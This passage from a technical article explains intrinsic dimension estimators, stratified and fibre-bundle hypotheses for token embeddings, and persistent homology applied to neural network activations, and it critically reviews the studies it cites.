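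Their alternative, *Gride*, compares more distant neighbours. In its usual form, it uses the ratio $q = T_{2k}/T_k$, which has the probability density

$$f(q) = \frac{d\,(q^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,q^{d(2k-1)+1}}, \qquad q>1$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalizing constant. A computer searches for the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. Setting $k=1$ gives TwoNN, and a larger $k$ measures dimension at a larger scale.

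The dimension $d$ can be roughly checked directly from the median of $T_{2k}/T_k$, where $T_k$ is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The number of neighbours doubles between the two distances, so the median ratio is about $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred. High estimates therefore depend on very small differences between distances. Estimates also tend to be too low in high dimensions, because even the nearest neighbours are far away and density is unlikely to be constant between them. Estimates above about 20 are usually treated as lower bounds.

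### The rise and fall over layers

*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional networks trained to classify images, using 500 images from each of seven categories and averaging the results. In two of the three families of networks, VGG and ResNet, the estimated dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about 20 to 40 percent of the way through the network, then fell. It stayed flat in a VGG-16 with random weights. Trained networks with lower estimates in the last hidden layer tended to make fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94.

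These estimates were far below the linear ones. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, explaining 90 percent of the variance took about 200 principal components, while TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18. Ansuini and colleagues also sampled points from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activations. The TwoNN estimate for these points was about a hundred times the estimate for the real activations, and it kept growing with the sample size. The low estimate for the real activations therefore reflects structure that the covariance matrix does not describe.

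*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in transformers. In three models trained on protein sequences, the TwoNN estimate peaked at about 20, 25 and 32, and the peak was higher in larger models. The estimate then dropped to between 5 and 7 for much of the network and rose again near the end. In image transformers, it peaked at 25 to 32 and fell to about 22. The category of an image, or the evolutionary family of a protein, was easiest to recover from an activation's neighbours in the layers after the first peak, where the estimate was low.

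The most detailed study of dimension in language models is *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024). They gave five models passages of 20 words or other text units, recorded the activation at the last token and estimated the dimension with Gride. The activations had 4,096 coordinates, but the estimates were in the tens. In four models, the estimate began to rise around layer 6 or 7 of 32, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The estimate stayed low when they shuffled the words, and untrained models showed no peak.

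Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak in dimension as the phase in which a model first forms an abstract representation of its input. Around the start of the peak, probes became worse at recovering sentence length. During the peak, probes for grammar and meaning, which had to detect changes such as two swapped words or a randomly replaced noun, reached roughly their best accuracy. Both the peak and these changes in accuracy came later in OPT, which makes a coincidence less likely. Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict the next token better (rank correlation 0.65 across 15 combinations of model and text collection). In these tests, they did not change the dimension to see whether language processing suffered.

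In transformers, Valeriani and colleagues found abstract information after the peak in dimension, while Cheng and colleagues found it during the peak. The difference may come from their methods. Valeriani and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens and looked at neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained probes.

### Why true dimension cannot rise

A rise in the estimate is not a rise in true dimension, according to Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. Their proof uses a property of most network layers. A function $f$ is *Lipschitz* if there is a fixed number $L$ such that, for all $x$ and $y$,

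$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

A map is Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor $L$. Linear and convolutional layers, common activation functions, pooling, normalization and residual additions are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them.

Consider a ball of radius $r$ around an activation $x$. The layer sends everything in it into the ball of radius $Lr$ around $f(x)$, which must therefore contain at least as much probability. Writing $Q$ for probabilities after the layer,

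$$Q_{f(x)}(Lr) \ge P_x(r)$$

Now take logarithms and divide by $\ln(Lr)$. For small $r$ this number is negative, so the inequality reverses:

$$\frac{\ln Q_{f(x)}(Lr)}{\ln(Lr)} \le \frac{\ln P_x(r)}{\ln L+\ln r}$$

As $r$ shrinks to zero, $\ln L$ becomes negligible next to $\ln r$. The left side becomes the dimension after the layer and the right side the dimension before it, so a Lipschitz layer cannot raise the dimension. It can lower it, for example by flattening a sheet into a line. Continuity alone would not rule out an increase, since a space-filling curve maps a line continuously onto a square.

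The proof works at each point separately, so it also covers data that lie on several disconnected manifolds, such as one for each category of image. Schulte and Rügamer estimated each category's dimension on its own in several convolutional networks and still found that it rose.

The proof shows that the trend in the estimates is wrong wherever they rise, though researchers often defend them as too low but still showing the right trend. Schulte and Rügamer also conclude that the estimates are not at all indicative of true dimension. This does not quite follow, because true dimension can fall, so some of the decline in later layers could be real. But since the estimator is wrong in the early layers, its estimates in later layers need independent evidence.

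A dimension estimate can be useful even when it doesn't match the true dimension. In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) noted that true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer, but kept TwoNN as a measure of complexity. They trained small transformers on modular division, a task on which a network may memorize the training examples long before it can solve new ones. The estimate dropped suddenly when the networks began to solve new examples. Its lowest value averaged 8.5 in networks that learned the task and 16.2 in those that did not.

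### What the proof assumes about attention

Standard self-attention is not Lipschitz over the whole of activation space, as Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge, but it is Lipschitz on any bounded region. A trained model's activations stay within such a region if its inputs have a maximum length, so this exception doesn't explain the observed rises. In layers that send each token to a few selected subnetworks, a small change in the input can abruptly switch which subnetworks are used. Such a layer still can't raise the dimension if it is Lipschitz on each of finitely many pieces of its input space.

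A more serious problem is that the proof compares a layer's entire input with its entire output. This suits the data of Ansuini and colleagues, who recorded whole layers, but Cheng and colleagues recorded only the last token. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to the last one, so two prompts can have the same last-token activation in one layer and different ones in the next, in which case no function maps the first set of points to the second.

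The dimension at a single token can rise from one layer to the next. Many vision transformers collect information about the image in a special token, which starts as the same vector for every image, so its dimension is zero before the first layer and can be higher afterwards. The proof still shows that it cannot exceed the dimension of the full set of inputs. The dimension of the averages over tokens that Valeriani and colleagues used can also rise, because the average in one layer does not determine the average in the next.

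### Why text has dimension zero

Schulte and Rügamer have another argument for language models, which does not depend on the Lipschitz property or the choice of token. A vocabulary is finite, so all possible prompts of finite length could be written in one numbered list. A deterministic model produces one activation for each prompt token in each layer, so the possible activations could be listed too.

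If an activation $y$ occurs with probability $c > 0$, every ball around it has probability at least $c$. As the radius $r$ shrinks to zero, the numerator in the definition of pointwise dimension stays between $\ln c$ and 0 while the denominator, $\ln r$, goes to minus infinity, so the limit is zero. The true dimension is therefore zero in every layer of a language model, and any positive value is wrong as an estimate of this limit.

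Probably no one does. By the same definition, the 150 points along Haiku's curve of character counts have dimension zero, and they form a curve only at distances larger than the gaps between them. Digital images would also have dimension zero, since each pixel has a finite number of possible values. Schulte and Rügamer exempt images because pixels approximate light, which varies continuously. That is reasonable, but text about temperatures or dates could also be treated as approximating something continuous.

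### Dimension at a finite scale

Cheng and colleagues treated dimension as dependent on scale, so they varied $k$ and looked for a range in which the Gride estimate was stable. For samples of 10,000 passages, they usually chose a $k$ of around 32, and halving or doubling $k$ changed the estimates little.

Dimension in this sense can rise even under a Lipschitz map. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that stretching a manifold strongly along one coordinate makes its measured dimension one. For example, if 100 points are scattered over a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide, neighbours are typically several units apart, so the strip looks like a line and TwoNN gives about one. If a layer then shrinks the length by a factor of 1,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about two, even though the true dimension was already two and no two points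 have moved further apart.

Multiplying by a matrix cannot raise rank, but Kvinge and colleagues note that it can raise stable rank. For example, a matrix with singular values 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01. Multiplying it by a matrix that shrinks the first direction tenfold makes both singular values 1 and raises the stable rank to 2.

Schulte and Rügamer suggest that a reliable estimator's dimension estimate should never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This requirement is fair only for estimators meant to recover the dimension in the limit of small scales, because an estimator of dimension at a finite scale should give a higher value when a layer stretches a thin strip into a square.

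The peak in language models can therefore be a real change at the scale of the measurement even if the model has not created new independent features. Differences in grammar or meaning may have been present in earlier layers and later grown large enough to affect which activations are neighbours. The distances being compared also change from layer to layer, because $k$ fixes the number of neighbours and not the radius.

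### What drives the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the expansion of the activations contributes to the rise in Llama, Mistral and Pythia. The activations grew longer from layer to layer, and the distances between neighbours grew with them. The number of coordinates could not have caused the rise, because it was 4,096 in every layer. Average cosine similarity didn't follow the pattern either, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia.

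Uniform expansion cannot do so by itself. If every distance grows by a factor $c$, then

$$\frac{cT_2}{cT_1} = \frac{T_2}{T_1}$$

and none of the three estimators changes. The estimates rise when short distances grow by a larger *factor* than long ones. If distances of 1 and 2 both increase by 10, their ratio falls from 2 to 1.09, and $1/\ln q$ rises from 1.4 to 11.5. Schulte and Rügamer observed something like this in the early layers, where near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts. Independent variation in many additional directions could have this effect, because it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. In convolutional networks, activations tended to become shorter over the layers, so growing length is not a general explanation for the pattern.

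The entropy of the spectrum fits the dimension estimates better. Schulte and Rügamer calculated it from the shares of variance, so its exponential is the second effective rank in the table above. In language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks, the entropy changed across layers much as the estimated dimension did. Schulte and Rügamer propose that the estimates reflect how widely variance is spread over linear directions. A Lipschitz map can raise entropy without contradiction, as when it turns the strip into a square.

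Entropy and nearest-neighbour estimates are not equivalent. A circle and a filled disc can have the same covariance matrix, and hence the same entropy, although their local dimensions are one and two. Ansuini and colleagues generated Gaussian points with the same covariance as the activations of VGG-16, and the TwoNN estimate for these points was about a hundred times as high. Training changed the TwoNN curve over the layers of VGG-16 from flat to humped, but the number of principal components needed for 90 percent of the variance followed a similar course before and after training. When entropy and a nearest-neighbour estimate rise together, variance spreading across more directions may explain both. If only the nearest-neighbour estimate changes, there must be another explanation, such as curvature or clustering.

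## Is activation space one smooth surface or pieces of different dimension?

Estimators such as TwoNN usually give one dimension for a whole cloud of points, which is useful only if the dimension is about the same everywhere. If half the points lay on a curve and half on a ten-dimensional surface, TwoNN would give about 1.8, which is wrong for both halves. To detect such a mixture, researchers have to estimate the dimension around each point separately.

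### Four hypotheses

The *manifold hypothesis* is that the data lie close to a single manifold, so the local dimension is the same at every point. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) note in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* that AI researchers often assume this without saying so.

A *union of manifolds* consists of several manifolds that do not touch, such as one for photographs of cats and another for photographs of cars. Each manifold has a constant dimension, but different manifolds can have different dimensions.

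In a stratified space, pieces of different dimension can meet. Formally, the space $X$ is built up in nested steps,

$$X_0 \subset X_1 \subset \dots \subset X_n = X$$

where the points added at step $i$ form an $i$-dimensional manifold, or there are none. For the kite on its string, $X_0$ is the knot, $X_1$ adds the string and $X_2$ adds the sail (leaving aside the sail's edge and the string's other end).

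A *fibre bundle* is a base surface with the same extra dimensions attached at every point. In a long ribbon, for example, the base is the line along its length, and the fibre at each point is the short line across it. The ribbon is two-dimensional up close but looks like a line at distances much larger than its width. In a neural network, the base might represent meaning and the fibres might be noise.

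| Hypothesis | Local dimension | Points inside a growing ball |
|---|---|---|
| One manifold | The same everywhere | Increase at a steady rate |
| Separate manifolds | Constant on each piece | Increase, stop at a gap, then increase again |
| Stratified space | Changes where strata meet | Increase faster or more slowly once the ball reaches another stratum |
| Fibre bundle | The same everywhere close up, lower at larger scales | Increase fast, then more slowly |

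The "rate" is the exponent $d$ in $r^d$ from the ball-counting estimate above. Combinations are also possible, such as a stratified base with fibres attached.

### Counting tokens in a growing ball

Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, looked for changes in this rate among input embeddings. These are the vectors a model looks up for the tokens in its vocabulary before the first layer. GPT-2, for example, has 50,257 of them with 768 coordinates each. The method applies the ball-counting estimate at many radii instead of two:

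1. Sort the distances from one token to all the others, and call the $k$-th distance $r_k$.
2. Plot $\ln k$ against $\ln r_k$. If the tokens are evenly spread, $k$ is proportional to the volume inside the ball, and the slope is the local dimension $n$.
3. Look for places where the slope changes.

For small $r$, the volume $v$ satisfies

$$\ln v \approx \ln K + n\ln r - \frac{R}{6(n+2)}\,r^2$$

where $K$ is a constant and $R$ is the scalar curvature, which is zero for a flat space. Curvature therefore bends the plot gradually. A sharp knee suggests that the dimension has changed, and a horizontal stretch indicates a gap without tokens.

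*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* turns this into a statistical test. Robinson and colleagues prove that if the tokens lie on a fibre bundle $T$ with base $S$, the volume of a ball around a token grows with exponent $\dim T$ until the ball reaches the edge of the fibre, and with the smaller exponent $\dim S$ after that. On a ribbon one centimetre wide, doubling the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 centimetres quadruples the area inside the ball, while doubling it from 10 to 20 centimetres only doubles the area. The exponent drops from two to one, and on a fibre bundle it can never rise. But around a point on the kite's string, the exponent is one until the ball reaches the sail, and then it rises.

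A significant change of slope in either direction therefore counts against a manifold, and a significant increase also counts against a fibre bundle. The researchers tested for increases separately at small and larger radii, with a significance level of 0.001. In GPT-2, the plot for the token "#" is straight, with a slope of about 53. The plot for "$" has a knee at a distance of 3.8 and another at 4.0, where the slope increases. Neither was significant.

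The proof applies only to radii below the surface's *reach*, the largest distance from the surface within which every point has a single closest point on it. A circle of radius 5 has a reach of 5, and sharper bends make the reach smaller. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, a token can fail the test because the surface, though smooth, bends sharply there.

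### How many tokens fail

The test covered four open models, including Llemma-7B, which specializes in mathematics. About one token in a thousand failed the manifold test.

| Model | Tokens | Fail manifold test | Fail fibre-bundle test, small / larger radii | Median dimension, small / larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 (0.14%) | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 (0.10%) | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
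| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 (0.12%) | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 (0.11%) | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

Robinson and colleagues report that their p-values account for multiple testing. The counts of rejected tokens are persuasive only if this correction applies to every token. At the 0.001 level, an uncorrected test would reject about 50 tokens by chance in each of GPT-2 and Pythia, and about 32 in each of the other two models. The tokens with the smallest p-values are better evidence. In all four models, the smallest p-value for the manifold test stays below 0.01 even when multiplied by the vocabulary size. Only one rejection of a fibre bundle, for the GPT-2 token "Xan", would survive the same correction.

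They also argue more broadly that the local dimension varies too much for a single manifold. At small radii, the middle half of GPT-2's tokens had estimates between 20 and 531. Some of this spread comes from the method. A slope of 4,096, as in Llemma, means that increasing the radius by less than 0.02 percent would double the number of tokens inside. Random vectors with 4,096 coordinates would also be expected to have this many neighbours at almost the same distance, and 32,016 tokens are far too few to fill out a surface of that dimension. The estimates also depend on the choice of radii. Robinson and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of plot to estimate a dimension of about 10 for most of Llemma's tokens, and they noted that the best range of radii is sensitive to the curve.

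Uneven spacing can also look like a change in dimension. Suppose tokens lie on a flat plane, with 10 of them within a distance of 1 from a given token. If they are evenly spread, about 40 lie within a distance of 2, and the slope is two. If the larger disc also contains a dense cluster of 120 tokens, the count is 160 and the slope is four, although the plane is still two-dimensional. Words do form clusters, so a knee alone does not prove that two strata meet.

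### Do the irregular tokens have several meanings?

In 2020, Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius proposed that singular points in word embeddings reflect words with several meanings. A word such as "bank" would lie where the region for money meets the region for rivers. Robinson and colleagues see support for this in tokens that fail the fibre-bundle test. For example, "affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder" is part of "launder", which can refer to clothes or to money.

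However, the same list includes "Malaysian", "donor" and "Thankfully", and many common words with several meanings are missing from it. The list would support the proposal only if ambiguous words made up a larger share of the irregular tokens than of the rest of the vocabulary. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, but no English word fails the manifold test in both. The researchers attribute such differences to training, but the differences would also be expected if many of the rejections were false alarms. They make it unlikely that ambiguity in English is the main cause.

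### From irregular tokens to unstable outputs

Robinson and colleagues argue that prompts containing irregular tokens are likely to produce less stable responses. They also argue that surrounding words cannot remove the irregularity at every prompt length, even though they usually make clear which meaning of "monitor" applies. The space of all sequences of $w$ tokens is the product of the space of sequences of $w-1$ tokens and the space of single tokens. If both spaces of sequences were smooth manifolds, the space of single tokens would have to be one too. So if the space of single tokens is singular, the space of sequences must also be singular for at least one of any two consecutive prompt lengths.

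They then ask whether singularities survive the model's calculations. Let $w$ be the length of the context window, $\ell$ the number of coordinates per token, $d$ the dimension of some manifold that contains all the tokens, and $m$ the number of output tokens observed. If

$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w$$

then almost all transformers, in a technical sense, carry the space of prompts into the space of outputs without changing its topology. Any singularities are preserved along with everything else. For Mistral, $w$ and $\ell$ are both 4,096, so with $d = 48$ it is enough to observe 97 output tokens. For GPT-2 with $d = 389$, one would need 1,038 tokens, which is more than its window of 1,024. With the larger-radius estimate of 14, one would need only 38.

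This falls well short of showing that outputs become unstable. The theorem covers "almost all transformers", which may not include a particular trained model. More importantly, a continuous map can preserve a kink without introducing a jump. A photograph of a folded sheet of paper shows the fold, but neighbouring points on the paper are still neighbours in the picture. The researchers inferred the instability from the theorem and did not measure it. They could measure it by comparing a model's responses to pairs of prompts with the same meaning, only one of which contains an irregular token.

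### Recovering the token space from responses

If a model's outputs preserve the topology of its token space, we should be able to study that topology without access to the embeddings. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025) tests this on Llemma-7B, whose public embeddings can serve as a check. The idea goes back to Floris Takens, who showed in 1981 that a series of measurements can reveal the shape of a system's hidden states.

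The researchers cleared the context, gave the model a single token and collected a response of 30 tokens. They repeated this to estimate the probabilities of the three most likely tokens at each position. They used the resulting 90 probabilities as new coordinates for the original token. By their theorem, more than $2d$ such coordinates preserve the topology for almost all models. They took $d$ to be at most 28, so 90 was enough.

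They then estimated the local dimension from the new coordinates. Most estimates were around 10, close to the larger-radius dimension of the original embeddings. Tokens with unusually few neighbours in the original space also tended to have lower estimates in the new one, though sampling error pulled all estimates towards the middle. The knees were no longer clearly visible, so the experiment gave each token one dimension instead of two and did not recover the strata. The researchers left other topological features, such as clusters and loops, for future work.

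Robinson and colleagues conclude that Llemma's tokens form a fibre bundle over a stratified base, except at a few tokens. They interpret the base as differences in meaning and the fibres as mostly noise with little effect on the responses, which would explain why only the base dimension reappeared. But the small-radius dimension of 4,096 is far above the assumed limit of 28, so the theorem does not guarantee that 90 numbers preserve the fibres.

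### What a rejection leaves open

Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that when a token fails the test, we can't tell from the result which structure should replace the manifold. The surface could have a sharp point at that token, two strata could meet there, or the surface could be smooth but bend more tightly than the test allows.

A vocabulary is also a finite set of isolated points, so it has dimension zero in the strict sense discussed earlier. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it bends sharply enough. A test can therefore rule out only manifolds that are reasonably flat at the distances between tokens.

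The results are also of little use for understanding most of the concepts discussed so far. A token's input embedding is the same in every sentence, so "monitor" has one vector whether it is a noun or a verb. The count of characters in a line and the answer to a question about weekdays exist only in the activations of later layers.

### Strata in hidden layers

Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, looked for strata in the last hidden layer of several language models. They took 500 texts from each of six collections of film reviews, product reviews, tweets and news articles, and trained a *mixture of experts*, a set of small models with a gating network that sets how much each contributes. Each of the seven experts reconstructed activations from its own dictionary of 32 directions. One expert could use only 8 directions at a time, another 12, and so on up to 32. If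 different texts need experts that use different numbers of directions, their activations may lie on pieces of different dimension.

The method divided the texts into five strata, and texts from similar collections tended to fall in the same stratum. To estimate the dimension of each stratum, Li and Sarwate counted the principal components needed for 75 percent of its variance. In Llama-3.2-1B, the counts were 2, 16, 4, 16 and 13.

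These numbers are weak evidence for a stratified space. Li and Sarwate set the number of strata to five in advance, so the method would also have divided a single smooth surface into five parts. Principal components measure global dimension, which can differ between two parts of the same curve if one is straighter than the other. The complexity of the experts also doesn't match their estimated dimensions, since Llama's two-dimensional stratum used 18.4 directions on average, almost as many as the 19.1 used by one of the 16-dimensional strata. The method does not identify points where strata meet, so the texts could equally well form separate manifolds.

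An *atlas* describes a space through many overlapping local maps, called charts. Mixtures of factor analysers also cover activations with local flat pieces, but an atlas adds rules for moving between them. A *sheaf* generalizes this idea by assigning data to each region and specifying how the data must agree where regions overlap.

Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, built such an atlas for layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, using about 200,000 activations from encyclopedia articles, web pages and computer code. Javidnia grouped the activations into 128 clusters and made each cluster a chart, with its own 32 principal components as axes. Javidnia then translated coordinates between neighbouring charts in two ways, once using the angles between the charts' axes and once using a regression on the activations near their shared border. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two translations disagreed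 by 0.20 on average and by 0.37 at most.

Small disagreements can add up around a loop of charts, and their total is called *holonomy*. It is zero if the disagreements cancel out and about 1 for a random rotation. The average over 84 loops was 0.55. Excluding the least reliable translations reduced the average to 0.46, so part of the original value was probably estimation error, but this left only 17 loops.

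Javidnia's results suggest that no single set of axes describes the layer equally well in all contexts. They do not show that the layer has pieces of different dimension, because path dependence also occurs on smooth surfaces. For example, if you carry an arrow on a sphere from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator and back to the pole, keeping it as parallel to itself as the surface allows, it returns turned by 90 degrees. Javidnia uses the word "strata" to mean types of context, such as prose and code, not pieces of different dimension, and the measurements would work without dividing contexts this way.

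### Numbers in GPT-2

The number tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary come closest to forming a stratum for a nameable concept. In *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis*, Dey, Robinson and colleagues (2024) found that most of the 1,694 numeric tokens form a cluster separate from the rest of the vocabulary. Their median local dimension was 15.8, compared with 498 for the other tokens. Robinson and colleagues also found a smaller group of low-dimensional tokens that mostly relate to dates and current events.

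Dey and colleagues suggest that this geometry makes GPT-2 bad at mathematics. A transformer is continuous and sends nearby tokens to nearby outputs, so GPT-2 might treat numbers as interchangeable. Llemma-7B has only 44 numeric tokens, which are not close together, and it correctly answered five times as many questions as GPT-2 on a set of over 160,000 mathematical questions.

But Llemma also has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was trained for mathematics, which could explain the difference even if geometry has no effect. Continuity also doesn't prevent a model from telling nearby points apart. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts as points close together on a curve, and it uses them to break lines in the right place. A separate cluster of numbers is also as consistent with a union of manifolds as with a stratified space. To isolate the effect of the geometry, researchers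 could train two models of the same size on the same text, giving one far fewer numeric tokens, and compare their clustering and arithmetic.

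## How are loops, holes and separate pieces detected?

*Persistent homology* counts the separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids in a cloud of points. It can distinguish a ring from an open curve, which dimension estimates cannot do because both shapes have the same local dimension. The counts are called *Betti numbers*. A circle has one piece, one loop and no void, written (1, 1, 0). A filled disc has (1, 0, 0), and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, has (1, 2, 1).

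### From points to a barcode

Strictly speaking, a finite set of points has no loops, so the method first has to connect them. The most common construction, the Vietoris–Rips complex, needs only the distances between points:

1. Choose a threshold and join any two points that are no further apart than this.
2. Fill in every triangle whose three sides are present, and every tetrahedron whose six edges are present.
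3. Count the connected pieces, and the loops that no set of triangles fills.
4. Raise the threshold from zero and record when each piece or loop appears and disappears.

A piece disappears when it merges with another, and a loop disappears when triangles cover it. A *barcode* records these changes with one bar for each piece or loop. Researchers usually treat long bars as structure and short ones as noise.

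If seven points are equally spaced on a circle of radius one, two points $k$ steps apart are at distance $2\sin(\pi k/7)$, which is 0.87, 1.56 or 1.95 for $k = 1$, 2 or 3.

| Threshold | What happens | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The points are separate | 7 | 0 |
| 0.87 | Each point joins its two neighbours | 1 | 1 |
| 1.56 | Thin triangles form a closed band, leaving the hole open | 1 | 1 |
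| 1.95 | All points are joined and triangles cover the hole | 1 | 0 |

The loop appears at $2\sin(\pi/7) \approx 0.87$ and disappears at $2\sin(3\pi/7) \approx 1.95$, so its bar is 1.08 long.

### A ring or seven clusters?

If each point is replaced with a tight cluster of radius 0.05, the points within each cluster join by a threshold of 0.1, leaving seven pieces. These merge into a loop at about 0.87, and the loop disappears at about 1.95, each give or take 0.1. This barcode is nearly the same as before, so the barcode of the weekday centroids, like their distances and eigenvalues, does not distinguish a ring from seven clusters.

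With many activations for each day, the record can show gaps between the days. On a densely filled ring, the loop would appear almost immediately and last until about $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$. But a continuous ring sampled at only seven values would leave the same gaps as seven discrete states, so researchers also need the interventions described earlier to tell the two apart.

Stray points can also hide the gaps between clusters. Gupta and colleagues measured a scatter of 0.23 ring radii around each weekday in web text. If that scatter is bell-shaped and equal in all directions, about 0.3 percent of a day's points lie past the halfway line towards a given neighbour. That would be about 90 of the 32,799 excerpts in the test, probably enough to link the clusters at a low threshold. The barcode would then look like that of a filled ring, although almost all the points are in seven groups.

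### What the stability theorem guarantees

Small errors in the points cause only small errors in the barcode. If every point moves by at most $\delta$, every distance changes by at most $2\delta$. Any link or triangle present at threshold $r$ before the move is therefore present at $r+2\delta$ after it, and the same is true in reverse. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer first proved the *stability theorem* in a general form in 2005. It implies that each appearance and disappearance shifts by at most $2\delta$, so only bars no longer than $4\delta$ can vanish or newly appear. The bar for the seven-point loop therefore survives as long as $\delta$ is below 0.27.

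In high dimensions, this guarantee covers only small amounts of noise per coordinate. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $D$ coordinates moves a point by about $\sigma\sqrt D$. In 4,096 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.004 per coordinate moves a point by about 0.26, which is almost the largest movement the guarantee covers.

The theorem allows for the worst case, in which points move in whatever directions do the most damage. Random noise does less harm, because it adds about the same amount to every squared distance:

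$$d_{\text{noisy}}^2 \approx d^2 + 2D\sigma^2$$

The table applies this formula to the seven points in 4,096 dimensions, ignoring random variation between pairs.

| Noise per coordinate | Typical movement of a point | Loop appears | Loop disappears | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 1.95 | 2.25 |
| 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 1.98 | 2.11 |
| 0.02 | 1.28 | 2.01 | 2.66 | 1.33 |
| 0.05 | 3.20 | 4.61 | 4.93 | 1.07 |

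Noise of 0.004 hardly affects the loop, even though the theorem guarantees very little at that level. Noise of 0.05 makes the loop barely detectable, but it moves a point by only about 0.07 within the plane of the ring, so anyone who knew the plane would still see a clear circle. Averaging the activations from 20 prompts reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5, if the noise is independent across prompts.

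*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) shows how noise can hide a loop, using 1,000 points from a circle of radius one. In two dimensions, noise pushed some points into the middle, so the hole filled up too early. In 50 dimensions, the middle stayed empty, but all distances became so similar that the true loop could not be distinguished from accidental ones. With noise of 0.25 per coordinate, persistent homology based on ordinary distances failed to detect the loop in about 30 or more dimensions.

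### Distances based on random walks

Even when the distances between points become similar, a point's nearest neighbours still carry information about the underlying shape. Damrich and colleagues link each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and calculate new distances from the resulting graph. Modell and colleagues used the shortest route through the links to measure distances along curves. For Damrich and colleagues, this method improved the results only modestly, probably because one wrong link can create a shortcut.

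Random walks are less sensitive to a single link. Let $H_{ij}$ be the average number of steps a walker needs to get from point $i$ to point $j$ by following links at random. The *effective resistance* between the points is

$$\tilde d_{ij} = \frac{H_{ij}+H_{ji}}{\sum_m n_m}$$

where $n_m$ is the number of links at point $m$. In large graphs, this value depends almost entirely on the number of links at the two endpoints, so Damrich and colleagues use a corrected version. A related measure, *diffusion distance*, compares where walkers from the two points are likely to be after a fixed number of steps. Both are small when many routes connect two points, and one stray link hardly changes them.

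Effective resistance and diffusion distance both detected the loop in the noisy 50-dimensional circle at noise levels where ordinary distances failed. They also performed best on six sets of gene-activity data with known cycles. But on a torus with 1,000 points, effective resistance did no better than ordinary distance, and diffusion distance did poorly. Both improved with denser sampling. Some long bars in the gene data belonged to implausible loops, so Damrich and colleagues recommend inspecting which points a loop passes through.

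These remedies would not settle the weekday question. Seven centroids are too few for a useful neighbour graph. If the graph were built from many activations in tight clusters instead, all of a point's nearest neighbours could belong to the same day. The graph would then split into seven disconnected pieces.

### Does topology become simpler from layer to layer?

In the best-known application to neural networks, *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020), Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim trained small networks to separate two classes of points with deliberately tangled shapes, such as nine pairs of interlocking rings. They trained at least 30 networks for each design, then calculated the Betti numbers of one class in every layer, using shortest paths through a neighbour graph as distances. The numbers fell from layer to layer, usually until the class was a single piece without holes.

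They fell fastest in networks with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero and can therefore merge different points. Networks with tanh, a smooth function that never maps two different numbers to the same value except through rounding, simplified the shapes more slowly.

At a threshold of 1.5, the sum of the Betti numbers for images of the handwritten digit 0 fell from 525 in the input to 199 after one ReLU layer and to 1 after six. With tanh, it was still 9 after ten layers. At a threshold of 3.5, the sum for the ReLU network was 1 in every layer, including the input, so the apparent simplification depends on the threshold.

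In *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, Beshkov (2025) reran the experiments on the artificial shapes and reproduced the rapid fall in Betti numbers. He then computed them with a method that checks whether the network sends different inputs to exactly the same point, and they fell much more gradually. The early layers had probably squeezed parts of the shapes close together without merging them, which changes the geometry but not the topology. In another test, a network bent a line until its ends nearly met, and persistent homology detected a loop that wasn't there. Beshkov's method can miss merged points in regions without data, and it requires too much computation for large networks.

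### Loops in the layers of language models

Nobody knows the true topology of a language model's activations in advance, so the results need a comparison. Some studies compare their data with a *null model*, which keeps some properties of the data but destroys the structure in question. Others compare one set of real activations with another.

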